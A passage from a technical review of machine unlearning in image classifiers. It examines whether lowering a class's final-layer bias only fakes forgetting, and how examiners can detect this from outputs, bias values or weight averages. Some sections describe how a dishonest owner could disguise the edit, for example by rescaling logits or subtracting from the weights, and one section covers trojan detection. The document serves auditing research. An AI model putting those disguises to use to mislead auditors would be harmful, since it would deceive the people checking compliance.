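The same effect is a problem in class-incremental learning, where a network learns some classes first and others later, when most or all of the old images are no longer available. The aim is to keep the old classes, and the usual difficulty is that the network stops predicting them. Like a forget class during fine-tuning, the old classes appear in few training images or none.

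In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) traced much of this loss to the last layer. They taught a 32-layer ResNet the classes of CIFAR-100 in five groups of 20, keeping only 2,000 old images. After the last group, the network's accuracy on all 100 classes was 40.34%, and it assigned far too many images to the newest 20. They then froze the feature extractor and retrained only the classification head on all the images, old and new, which raised accuracy to 60.93%. The network's features had therefore kept much more information about the old classes than its predictions reflected.

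A much smaller repair achieved about four-fifths of the gain from retraining the whole head, raising accuracy to 56.69%. Wu and colleagues multiplied the logits of all the new classes by one number and added another, choosing both with a small balanced set of images. Adding a constant to a group of logits is the same as shifting the biases of those classes, so part of the repair was a bias edit in reverse. Even retraining the head did not match a network trained on all the classes together, which suggests that the features had deteriorated too.

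Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured the features separately. They trained a ResNet on two tasks made from CIFAR-10, one after the other. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, but a linear probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Over a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a linear probe still reached 64.8% after the last task.

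But their networks had a separate head for each task, so training on a new task did not lower the old biases. The old head failed because the features had changed and no longer matched it. The experiment is good evidence that features can remain useful after predictions fail, but it doesn't test for bias drift.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies a closer parallel to unlearning by fine-tuning. A network that can already recognize all the classes is fine-tuned on only some of them, usually with images in a new style such as sketches. In one case, accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to 3%, while accuracy on the others rose by roughly 60 percentage points.

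To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest. Measured this way, accuracy on the absent classes rose after fine-tuning. The network could also still distinguish the absent classes from one another when its predictions were limited to them. The problem was that the fine-tuned classes now scored too high relative to the absent ones. Adding a single constant to the logits of all the absent classes restored much of the lost accuracy.

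The model appears to forget the class even though its developer did not want it to. The constant corrects the scores whether the biases, the weights or the features lowered them, so its success does not prove that the biases were responsible. The result held for different learning rates and amounts of weight decay with stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent on small batches, but poorly chosen settings did noticeable damage with the Adam optimizer.

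Adding a constant to some of the logits can recover most, but not all, of a loss in accuracy. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, studied a method that stores a few old images with the logits the network gave them at the time, and later trains the network to reproduce those logits. When they stopped matching the stored logits of classes that the network learned only after it stored the image, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 14.9 percentage points. They then added one number to the logits of the newest classes, chosen so that the average probability of those classes equalled their share of the data. The bias gradient vanishes at this same balance. The correction reduced the drop in accuracy to 1.8 points.

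In another test, they swapped the stored scores among the older classes, so that the network learned the wrong resemblances between them. The swap lowered performance by 4.3 points before the correction and 4.0 after it. A constant can repair a skew between old and new classes, but it can't restore information about which classes resemble each other.

The effect also varies between classes. The gradient on an absent class is largest when the training images resemble it, because the network then gives it a higher probability. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured how strongly the new classes' gradients acted on the last-layer parameters of each old class. This helped predict which old classes the network would forget most. The mismatch between the gradients from a class's few stored images and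 those from its full training data was a stronger predictor, and the two measures tended to be high for the same classes. Because dogs resemble cats, fine-tuning CIFAR-10 without cats should lower the cat bias more if dogs remain in the data.

Features don't necessarily survive indefinitely either. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that a small store of old images was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, while the head needed far more, and the gap closed only when nearly all the old data was available. For networks with no old images, they derived that once the training loss has reached zero, weight decay shrinks what remains of the old classes in the features by a constant factor at each step. It also limits the growth of the feature values that would drown out this remainder, so overall it may either increase or reduce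 forgetting in the features. Long fine-tuning on the retained classes might therefore turn some apparent forgetting into real forgetting, but a low forget accuracy doesn't indicate how much.

A developer who retrains or fine-tunes a network in good faith can thus end up with a low bias for the missing class. Hatami and colleagues similarly write that a large negative bias neither demonstrates successful unlearning nor necessarily harms the network. Cross-entropy training normally produces a slightly lower bias for a class absent from the data, so such a bias is no evidence that anyone edited it.

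## Can the edit be detected from the model's outputs alone?

Many classifiers are available only as a service that takes a picture and returns a label, perhaps with probabilities. An examiner can use these outputs to measure forget accuracy and retained accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues found that the edited model passes on both. Whether the examiner can find out more depends on how detailed the outputs are and what the examiner can compare them with.

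### With the original model's outputs on record

The most conclusive check compares the model's probabilities for the same images before and after the supposed unlearning. The logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities, called their log-odds, equals the difference between their logits, so the examiner can calculate this difference without seeing the logits. The edit lowers the log-odds of the forget class against every other class by exactly $\beta$ on every image and leaves the log-odds between any other two classes unchanged.

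The table shows this for the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 2 for deer, and for a dog photograph with logits of 4, 8 and 3. The owner has lowered the cat bias by 15.

| Photograph | Classes compared | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat against dog | 3 | −12 | −15 |
| cat | cat against deer | 7 | −8 | −15 |
| cat | dog against deer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
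| dog | cat against dog | −4 | −19 | −15 |
| dog | cat against deer | 1 | −14 | −15 |
| dog | dog against deer | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A retrained model would not produce this pattern. Its features and weights are different, so its log-odds would differ from the original's by amounts that vary between images and classes. In a network with ten classes, a single image gives nine log-odds that must all fall by the same amount. If a few dozen images give the same result, the examiner can be confident that the service is still running the original network with a constant subtracted. The test can't show whether the owner changed the stored bias or is running a small program that adjusts the outputs before sending them.

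An owner could try to disguise the edit by also dividing all the logits by a number $T$, a common way to make a network's probabilities less extreme. The forget class's log-odds would then no longer fall by a constant, but each new value would equal $(\text{old value} - \beta)/T$, so plotting the new values against the old ones would still give a straight line.

Rounding is a bigger obstacle. If the service gives four decimal places, the edited model's probability of 0.000006 for cat becomes zero, and the examiner can't calculate its logarithm. The examiner can still calculate the ratio of the dog probability to the deer probability, which is about 53 before the edit and 55 after it. The small difference comes from the rounding. This part of the test also works if the owner has removed "cat" from the output.

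### With fewer records

If the service returns only labels, the examiner can't determine $\beta$, because every value above the forget class's largest lead gives the same labels. Labels from the original model are still useful, because the edit can change a label only where that model predicted the forget class. On all other images, the old and new labels must agree. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree on every one of thousands of images, even if equally accurate, because they make some different mistakes.

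Without any old outputs, a very low probability for "cat" is weak evidence of the edit, since a network retrained without cats also gives that label a low probability. But the edit lowers the cat logit equally on all images, so pictures of cats still have much higher log-odds for "cat" than pictures of ships do. An examiner with precise probabilities can therefore multiply each probability for "cat" by a large constant, rescale each image's probabilities to add up to one, and check whether the classifier labels cats correctly again. In the example, multiplying 0.000006 by $e^{15}$ and rescaling restores the original 95%. If the examiner doesn't know $\beta$, a few labelled pictures of cats and other things are enough to find a constant that works.

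On a retrained network, no constant should work nearly as well. But success doesn't prove that anyone edited a bias, because Mai and colleagues restored much of the lost accuracy in the same way after ordinary fine-tuning. The check therefore detects apparent forgetting in general, as long as the owner hasn't rounded the probabilities or removed the class from the output.

An examiner who has only the model's current labels can see that it never predicts "cat", but the same would be true of a model retrained without cats. The only remaining clue is which labels the model assigns to cats instead, and to interpret it the examiner needs to know which labels a retrained model would assign.

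### Head distillation and the usual output tests

Researchers usually compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model. Jeon and colleagues tested whether such comparisons can detect a change confined to the last layer. Their method, head distillation, freezes the original model's feature extractor and trains only the head to reproduce the original model's outputs with the forget class masked. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this took 6.2 seconds.

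They scored the result with two measures besides accuracy. One is based on membership inference, an attack that tries to work out from a model's output whether an image was in its training data. It exploits the fact that networks tend to be more certain about images they have trained on. Jeon and colleagues measured certainty by the entropy of the output probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

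Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The test used a small classifier trained to distinguish retained training images from test images by the entropy of the model's outputs. This classifier was then applied to the training images of the forget class, and the score is the percentage it classified as training data. The original model scored 91.5% and the retrained one 10.6%, so an unlearned model should score close to 10.6%.

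Masking a class can lower this score without any change to the features. Suppose the original model gives a cat picture logits of 15 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for deer. The probability of cat is then about 99.99%, and the entropy is about 0.0007. With cat masked, the probabilities are 73% for dog and 27% for deer, and the entropy rises to 0.58, so the image now looks to the attacker like one the network wasn't trained on.

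The other measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the unlearned model's full list of probabilities, $p^u$, with the retrained model's, $p^r$. It averages the two lists and measures how far each is from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^u \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^r \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^u + p^r)$$

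The divergence between two identical lists of probabilities is zero. Suppose a retrained model gives the earlier cat photograph 90% for dog and 10% for deer. Its divergence from the original model, which gave cat 95%, is about 0.60. Its divergence from the edited model, which gives dog 98% and deer 2%, is about 0.02.

The table compares head distillation with five other methods. Random labelling trains the network on wrong labels for the forget images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. Gradient ascent increases the loss on the forget images, and ℓ1-sparse fine-tunes on the retained data while pushing many weights towards zero.

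| Method | Time (seconds) | Forget images taken for training data | Distance from the retrained model's 10.64% | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 6.2 | 2.05% | 8.59 | 0.519 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 177.3 | 1.56% | 9.08 | 0.469 |
| Fine-tuning | 386.3 | 0.17% | 10.47 | 0.574 |
| SalUn | 212.4 | 0.01% | 10.63 | 0.731 |
| Random labelling | 185.2 | 0.00% | 10.64 | 0.788 |
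| Gradient ascent | 240.1 | 25.37% | 14.73 | 0.591 |

Head distillation came closest to retraining on membership inference and second closest on Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its test accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's. But its features were identical to the original model's, which Jeon and colleagues confirmed with the information difference index, their measure of the information left in the features.

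The ranking depends on which methods are compared. In a longer list, three other methods came closer than head distillation to the retrained model on membership inference: fine-tuning only the last ten layers, retraining those ten layers from scratch, and Jeon and colleagues' own method, which reorganises the features. All three also had a lower divergence. Jeon and colleagues also removed five classes from a larger network on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. There, head distillation scored 7.1% on membership inference against 9.4% for retraining, and five methods came closer to the retrained score.

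The absolute divergence values are hard to interpret. By the formula above, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, yet Jeon and colleagues report 3.21 for the original model, so their figures must be on another scale. They can be used to compare methods, but not to judge how close 0.519 is to a perfect match. Membership inference results can also vary widely. One method in the longer list, which trains the network to imitate a deliberately bad teacher on the forget images, averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 43 points.

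Even so, the results show that a model with unchanged features can score about as well on these tests as one whose whole network was adjusted. The bias edit should score about the same as head distillation, because a large $\beta$ gives almost exactly the outputs that head distillation trains the head to copy.

### Where a retrained model sends the missing class

*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025), a later version of *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, examines which remaining classes a model assigns the forgotten images to. A ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles classifies most automobile images as trucks. A model whose automobile output has only been suppressed may classify fewer of them as trucks. The paper's test, the class membership inference attack (CMIA), measures this difference in four steps.

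1. The examiner trains one or more models without the forget class. The main experiments use three.
2. For each remaining class, such as truck, the examiner collects the truck logit for test images of trucks and of the other remaining classes, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from that one number.
3. The examiner applies this classifier to test images of the forget class and records how many pass as trucks. The remaining class with the highest share, averaged over the retrained models, is the forget class's nearest neighbour.
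4. The examiner repeats the measurement for that neighbour on the model under examination, training a new classifier on that model's own logits. A large difference from the retrained models' share indicates that the model did not come from retraining.

On this test, 90.1% of automobiles passed as trucks in the retrained models. The share was 76.7% after fine-tuning, 35.2% after random labelling, 17.1% after gradient ascent, 11.0% with ℓ1-sparse, 9.7% with SCRUB and 6.5% with SalUn. The share also fell on CIFAR-100, where retrained models classify beavers as shrews, from 74.9% after retraining to 6.5% with SalUn. All of these methods had reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero except gradient ascent, which averaged 14%, and ℓ1-sparse, which averaged 0.9%.

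The bias edit leaves the truck logit unchanged on every image, so an edited model must get the same score as the original. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues don't report that score, but they report a related case. They fine-tuned a network to match the original model's masked probabilities on automobiles, and a very large bias edit produces those same probabilities. Only 47.2% of automobiles passed as trucks. This figure isn't an exact prediction for the bias edit, because their training changed the whole network and could shift all of an image's logits together without affecting its probabilities.

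That freedom also weakens any test based on raw logits. Linear filtration, for example, shifts all the remaining logits together, and shifts them more on images that resemble the forget class, so it could let more automobiles pass as trucks without changing any probability. A version of the test for outside examiners avoids this problem by using probabilities. In this version, the original model was trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the examiner used the other half to train a single comparison model. The comparison model scored 83.1%, fine-tuning 66.8% and SalUn 2.1%, so the differences remain large without access to the original training data.

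### Making the outputs match

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also propose a method, Tilted REWeighting, that corrects this difference. It begins with the masked original output, $\tilde{p}_k$, and shifts probability towards the classes that most resemble the forget class:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{\tilde{p}_k(x)\, e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} \tilde{p}_j(x)\, e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between class $k$ and the forget class, calculated from their last-layer weights, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the output shifts. Suppose the masked output for an automobile is 50% truck and 50% ship, and truck's similarity score is 0.1 higher than ship's. With $\tau = 10$, the odds of truck over ship become $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, so truck's probability rises to 73%.

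The factor $e^{\tau s_k}$ is the same for every image, so multiplying by it is equivalent to adding the constant $\tau s_k$ to each remaining logit $k$. But adding these constants to the biases would also push some ships and airplanes towards "truck". The paper's method instead trains the network to produce the tilted probabilities on automobiles only, and the correct labels on all other classes. The table shows the effect of increasing $\tau$. On the paper's scale for ordinary membership inference, the retrained model scores 100 and the original model close to 0.

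| Model | Retained accuracy | Ordinary membership inference | Automobiles that pass as trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0$ | 94.35% | 99.94 | 47.2% |
| $\tau = 5$ | 94.37% | 98.94 | 76.1% |
| $\tau = 10$ | 94.28% | 97.65 | 82.1% |
| $\tau = 15$ | 93.78% | 97.49 | 87.8% |
| $\tau = 20$ | 77.67% | 98.72 | 98.6% |
| Retrained | 94.58% | 100 | 90.1% |

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use $\tau = 10$ throughout. They describe the 98.6% at $\tau = 20$ as stronger protection, but it is further from the retrained model's 90.1% than the $\tau = 15$ result is, so it is a worse match by the logic of their test.

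The row for $\tau = 0$ helps explain why head distillation can do well in one study while a similar output does badly in the other. The same network is almost indistinguishable from a retrained one by ordinary membership inference, yet it mistakes about half as many automobiles for trucks. Entropy doesn't depend on which class receives which probability. A prediction of 90% truck and 10% ship has the same entropy as one of 10% truck and 90% ship, so an entropy test can't detect that the probability went to the wrong class.

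The Jensen–Shannon divergence does take the classes into account, and on that measure head distillation was closer to retraining than most of the other methods, though not a perfect match. SalUn, which did very badly on the truck test, was also among the worst on divergence. The two sets of results are compatible because masking the forget class can produce outputs closer to a retrained model's than those of several established methods, yet still different enough for a test aimed at the nearest class to detect.

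U-LiRA, a stronger attack that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues adapted from earlier work, finds differences in all the methods. The attacker retrains several models, produces several others with the unlearning method under test, and learns to tell the two groups' predictions on forget images apart. The attack was right 97.5% of the time against SalUn, 72.6% against fine-tuning and 71.1% against Tilted REWeighting, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attacker must know, or at least guess, which method the owner used.

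Passing such tests doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the class. A variant of Tilted REWeighting that updates only two randomly chosen layers scored 94.7% on the nearest-class test, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 95.3% for retraining. An owner might get a similar result by training only the head on the tilted probabilities, which would change the outputs being tested but leave the old features in place.

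### Traces of unlearning in language models

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to recognise whether a large language model had undergone unlearning, using either its logits or the text it wrote. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even when the prompts were unrelated to the material the model was supposed to forget. Larger models were easier to detect. The researchers traced the signal to the models' internal activations, from which it spreads to the final layer.

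This result probably doesn't carry over to the bias edit. Editing only the last layer of an image classifier leaves no such signal in the activations and hardly affects the outputs for unrelated images. If the original model gives a picture of a ship a 0.01% probability of being a cat, the edit raises each of the other probabilities by only about 0.01% of its value. The probability for "cat" falls sharply, but the owner can hide that by rounding it or leaving it out. To detect the edit, an examiner would have to use pictures of cats, or of things the original model might mistake for cats.

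The closest equivalent for image classifiers is Baumhauer and colleagues' test for distinguishing masked networks from retrained ones. Training it required many networks of each kind, and it used their raw logits for images of the removed class. Someone examining a single commercial model rarely has anything comparable.

An outsider may also be able to find out what the owner removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker may be able to infer what a language model was made to forget even when no query recovers the forgotten knowledge. For an image classifier whose list of classes is public, counting the predicted labels can be enough. If the model never predicts one of the listed classes on a large and varied set of pictures that includes examples of it, that class is the obvious candidate, whether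 the owner edited a bias or retrained the network.

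## Can the bias values alone give the edit away?

An examiner who has a copy of the final model, but no earlier version of it and no record of its outputs, can still read its biases. There are ten in a CIFAR-10 network and 200 in a Tiny-ImageNet one. If the owner subtracted 15 from one bias, the examiner will see it at once. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because biases vary a little in every network and retraining without a class also lowers that class's bias. Zheng and colleagues propose three measures of how far the forget classes' biases lie below the others.

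### Three measures of a low bias

The Bias Stability Coefficient (BSC) depends on the bias gap, the difference between the mean bias of the retained classes, $\bar b_R$, and that of the forget classes, $\bar b_F$:

$$\mathrm{BSC} = \frac{1}{1 + |\bar b_R - \bar b_F|}$$

It is 100% when the two means are equal, 50% when they are one logit apart, and close to zero when the gap is large.

The other two measures compare the forget classes with the lowest bias among the retained classes. The Median Bias Gap (MBG) uses the median of the forget classes' biases, and the Minimal Bias Score (MBS) uses the lowest of them:

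$$\mathrm{MBG} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{median}(b_F) - \min(b_R)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MBS} = \sigma\big(\min(b_F) - \min(b_R)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5, or 50%. A score below 50% therefore means that the forget classes' median or lowest bias is below every retained bias. Zheng and colleagues treat higher scores as better on all three measures and 50% as the minimum target on the last two.

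Suppose a network has eight classes, and its owner has used some unlearning method on cats, deer and dogs.

| Class | Group | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | retained | 0.05 |
| bird | retained | 0.02 |
| frog | retained | 0.00 |
| ship | retained | −0.01 |
| truck | retained | −0.06 |
| cat | forget | −0.04 |
| deer | forget | −0.16 |
| dog | forget | −1.00 |

The retained biases have a mean of zero, and the lowest of them is −0.06, for truck.

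- The forget biases have a mean of −0.40, so the bias gap is 0.40 and the BSC is 1/1.40, or 71%.
- Their median is −0.16, which is 0.10 below truck's bias. The MBG is $\sigma(-0.10)$, or 47.5%.
- The lowest is −1.00, which is 0.94 below truck's. The MBS is $\sigma(-0.94)$, or 28%.

The measures can disagree because a mean or a median can hide an extreme value. If the three forget biases were −1, 0 and 1, their mean would be zero and the BSC would be 100%. The MBG would also pass, at 51%, but the MBS would be 28%. With only one forget class, the MBG and the MBS are equal.

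### Scores of the original, retrained and edited models

The published scores are easier to compare when converted back into logits. The size of the bias gap is $1/\mathrm{BSC} - 1$, and the distance between the forget class's bias and the lowest bias among the retained classes is $\ln\big(\mathrm{MBG}/(1-\mathrm{MBG})\big)$. The table gives the converted values for the networks from which Zheng and colleagues removed one class.

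| Dataset | Model | BSC | Distance from the retained mean | MBG | Position relative to the lowest retained bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 97.09% | 0.03 | 51.08% | 0.04 above |
| CIFAR-10 | retrained | 86.29% | 0.16 | 46.51% | 0.14 below |
| CIFAR-10 | bias edit | 6.26% | 15 | almost 0 | 15 below |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 99.71% | 0.003 | 50.81% | 0.03 above |
| CIFAR-100 | retrained | 97.62% | 0.02 | 49.76% | 0.01 below |
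| CIFAR-100 | bias edit | 3.84% | 25 | almost 0 | 25 below |
| Tiny-ImageNet | original | 99.52% | 0.005 | 50.63% | 0.03 above |
| Tiny-ImageNet | retrained | 98.33% | 0.02 | 50.07% | 0.003 above |
| Tiny-ImageNet | bias edit | 3.84% | 25 | almost 0 | 25 below |

Some of the published values are inconsistent. The $\beta$ values for Tiny-ImageNet do not match, as mentioned earlier, and the smallest MBG values seem to be ten times too large. For the edited CIFAR-10 network, the paper gives 0.000319%, but the formula gives 0.0000319%. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison, since both versions of each number are far outside the range of the other models.

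An edit this large is easy to see in the bias values. On CIFAR-10, it leaves a bias gap about 94 times as large as retraining does, and on the other two datasets the gap is more than a thousand times as large.

The other models' scores are harder to defend as a measure of unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model falls below the 50% line although it has never seen the forget class, and the original model passes while still recognising 93% of the class's test images. A measure of forgetting would have to rank the retrained model above the original.

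Which side of the 50% line a network falls on also depends partly on chance. Three classes picked at random from ten will include the one with the lowest bias 30% of the time. This seems to have happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment with three forget classes, where the untouched original network had an MBS of 49.91%. One of the three classes already had the lowest bias, by less than 0.004 logits. The number of classes matters too. The network retrained on Tiny-ImageNet passes partly because any of 199 other classes could have the lowest bias instead of the missing one.

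Zheng and colleagues say that the measures complement accuracy and do not replace it. The measures detect whether something has pushed one class's bias below the rest. They give no information about the features, because none of the formulas uses the features or the weights. The two unlearning methods that Zheng and colleagues propose illustrate this, since both are designed to keep the forget class's bias close to the others while leaving the feature extractor frozen.

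Conversely, an experiment by Hatami and colleagues shows that the final biases can shift strongly without affecting forgetting. Their method edits the layers' weights and leaves the final biases unchanged. When they then shifted those biases by as much as retraining had, neither retained accuracy nor forget accuracy changed.

### Finding the class without knowing its name

To calculate any of the three measures, the examiner must know which classes the owner wanted to remove. Trying each class in turn doesn't solve this, since the class with the lowest bias always falls below 50%. The examiner needs to know whether the lowest bias is unusually low for that network.

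Statisticians have standard tests for this. One of the simplest is Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. The examiner sorts the biases from lowest, $b_{(1)}$, to highest, $b_{(K)}$, and divides the gap between the lowest two by the whole range:

$$Q = \frac{b_{(2)} - b_{(1)}}{b_{(K)} - b_{(1)}}$$

In the example with eight classes, the lowest bias is −1.00, for dog, the next is −0.16, for deer, and the highest is 0.05. So $Q$ is 0.84/1.05, or 0.80. For eight values, a $Q$ above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test correctly identifies dog. It misses cat and deer, whose biases are close to those of the retained classes.

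In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) used this test on the final layer to look for trojans, which are networks that someone has secretly trained to give one chosen label to any image containing a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. They averaged the final-layer weights for each class and tested whether the highest average was an outlier. This needed no images and hardly any computing time. On a public collection of trojaned and clean networks, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. An examiner looking for a low bias could choose a cut-off in the same way, by running the test on clean networks of the same type.

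Dixon's test fails when the owner has edited several classes by the same amount. If the owner of the eight-class network lowers the biases for cat, deer and dog by a further 15, they become −15.04, −15.16 and −16.00. The gap between the lowest two is still 0.84, but the range is now 16.05, so $Q$ falls to 0.05 and the test detects no outlier. The same would happen with Zheng and colleagues' edited CIFAR-10 network, where the three lowered biases lie within about 0.05 of each other. Looking for the largest gap anywhere in the sorted list is safer. In the example, that gap is almost 15, between cat and truck, and all three edited classes lie below it.

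An outlier test can also identify the missing class in a model whose owner retrained it honestly. In the retrained CIFAR-10 network, the missing class's bias is 0.16 below the retained mean, while the lowest retained bias is only 0.02 below it. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the highest retained bias can't be more than about 0.15 above the retained mean. $Q$ is therefore at least 0.45, which exceeds the 90% cut-off of about 0.41 for ten values. In the network retrained on CIFAR-100, the missing class also has the lowest bias, but only by 0.01. On Tiny-ImageNet, a retained class has a lower bias than the missing one, so no test for the lowest value could find the missing class.

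### Rare classes and other innocent explanations

Most of these experiments use datasets with equal numbers of images per class, which keeps the biases close together. In Zheng and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network, the lowest of the nine retained biases is only about 0.01 below their mean. Real datasets are usually less balanced, and a class with few images can have a low bias even if nobody tried to remove the class.

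Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that classifiers trained on uneven data with ordinary random sampling had higher biases for common classes than for rare ones. When they sampled the rare classes more often, the pattern reversed. Sampling all classes equally removed the effect of class frequency but left some variation in the biases, which they attribute to the way training proceeds.

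Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why biases carry this information in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*. A plain grey or white image contains nothing to recognise. They prove that such an image gives features of zero in a simplified network with a normalisation layer, which rescales the features to a standard range. Its logits are therefore the biases, and the probabilities calculated from them are the network's default estimate of how common each class is. In a larger network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes, the logits for a blank image closely followed the class frequencies, but no longer did so when they removed the biases.

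These results put a rough limit on how low a rare class's bias should be. If the biases alone reflected the class frequencies, a class 100 times rarer than the most common one would have a bias 4.6 logits lower. In practice, the weights account for some of the difference. So if an examiner finds a bias three logits below the rest in a network trained on uneven data, they need to know how many images the class had. A bias 15 logits lower would imply a class millions of times rarer, which no ordinary image collection could contain.

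Uneven class sizes do not always hide signs of tampering. Fields and colleagues also tested networks trained on German traffic signs, with between 210 and 2,250 images per class. The trojan's target class stood out clearly in the average weights whether it was the smallest class or the largest.

### How small the edit can be

An owner who wants to avoid detection could subtract less than 15, but $\beta$ still has to exceed the forget class's largest lead to bring forget accuracy to zero. Zheng and colleagues don't report the smallest value that would work, but the softmax formula gives a lower limit. If the original network gives one cat picture a 99% probability of being a cat, no other class can have more than 1%, so the lead is at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. At 99.99%, it is at least 9.2. Well-trained networks often reach such probabilities on their clearest images.

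By contrast, matching the bias of the retrained CIFAR-10 model would take a shift of only about 0.19, from 0.03 above the mean bias of the retained classes to 0.16 below it. This lowers the odds of the class by 17% and changes the label only when the class's logit leads the runner-up by less than 0.19, so forget accuracy would hardly fall. On a balanced dataset, the owner therefore has to choose between an edit that works and one that is hard to see. The owner has more room for compromise if the classes differ in size, or if a forget accuracy of around 20%, for example, is good enough.

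A dishonest owner could still manipulate the three measures by rescaling the logits. If the owner divides all the weights and biases in the head by 100, every image keeps its label, because the order of the logits stays the same. But the bias gap of the edited CIFAR-10 network shrinks from 15 to 0.15. Its BSC rises from 6% to 87% and its MBG to just over 46%, both close to the retrained model's scores. Dixon's $Q$ doesn't change, because it is a ratio of two differences that shrink by the same factor. The rescaling is also easy to notice when running the model, because the top label would get a probability not much above 10% on almost every image.

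### Heads without biases

Some networks have no final-layer biases to inspect. Cheng and colleagues point out that modern designs often omit biases from individual layers and let the normalisation layers do the same job. An examiner could try feeding such a network a blank image and looking for one logit far below the others. This test is only approximate, because a blank image doesn't necessarily produce features of exactly zero.

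The owner of such a network can't make the bias edit in its usual form, but can get a similar result from the weights. In a ResNet-18 no feature is ever negative, so subtracting a small number $\delta$ from every weight of the forget class lowers its logit on every image:

$$z'_c(x) = z_c(x) - \delta \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

If the 512 features add up to 250 on a typical image, a $\delta$ of 0.06 lowers the logit by 15. The reduction now varies by image, but no other class's logit changes, so correct predictions on the retained classes stay correct, as they do after a bias edit.

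An owner could also use this method on a head that has biases. Zheng and colleagues' three measures would then be the same as for the original model, and an outlier test on the biases would find nothing. The examiner should therefore also compare the average weight of each class, as Fields and colleagues did. The subtraction lowers the forget class's average by exactly $\delta$, which is visible if the other classes' averages are close together.

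The average weight can also fall without an edit. When no feature is negative, training raises a class's weights only on images labelled with that class. Fields and colleagues use this to explain the trojan signature. A trojan's target class has an unusually high average weight because the attacker puts the trigger on images of every kind, and all of them give that class positive updates. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the same explanation, also only for networks with non-negative features. A class with no training images receives only negative updates, so its average should be unusually low. Fields and colleagues looked only for high averages, so their error rates may not apply to a search for low ones.

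### A leaked label is not a remembered class

Zheng and colleagues combine two questions in their idea of reliable unlearning: whether someone can tell from the model which class its owner removed, and whether the network still contains what it learned about that class. The answers are independent, and all four combinations occur.

| Model | Do the features still identify the class as well as before? | Do the biases reveal which class it was? |
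|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network with a bias edit | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 network with a constant subtracted from the weights instead | yes | no |
| CIFAR-10 network retrained without the class | no | yes |
| Tiny-ImageNet network retrained without the class | no | no |

A leaked label can do harm even if the network has forgotten the class completely. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives two reasons. Competitors may learn something about a company's plans from the categories it drops, and it may be possible to tell who asked for deletion. In a face recognition system with one class per person, a single low bias could reveal who made the request.

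The paper tests several ways of finding the forgotten class from the final model alone, using more than the biases. One method needs no training images. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximize the probability the model gives to a chosen class, then repeats this for every class. The results look like noise to a person, but the model usually classifies them with high confidence. For a class that was missing from the training data, the highest probability the attacker can reach is much lower, which reveals the class.

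The researchers measure success by how many classes the attacker correctly sorts into forgotten and retained, and compare the result with 50% for random guessing. But all four of their datasets have ten classes, so an attacker who always answers that no class is missing would score 90% when one class has been forgotten. With full access to the model, the noise method beat this baseline, scoring about 98.5% averaged over five unlearning methods and between 99.75% and 100% on retrained models. When the attacker could see only the output probabilities, the average was about 77%, worse than always answering "none".

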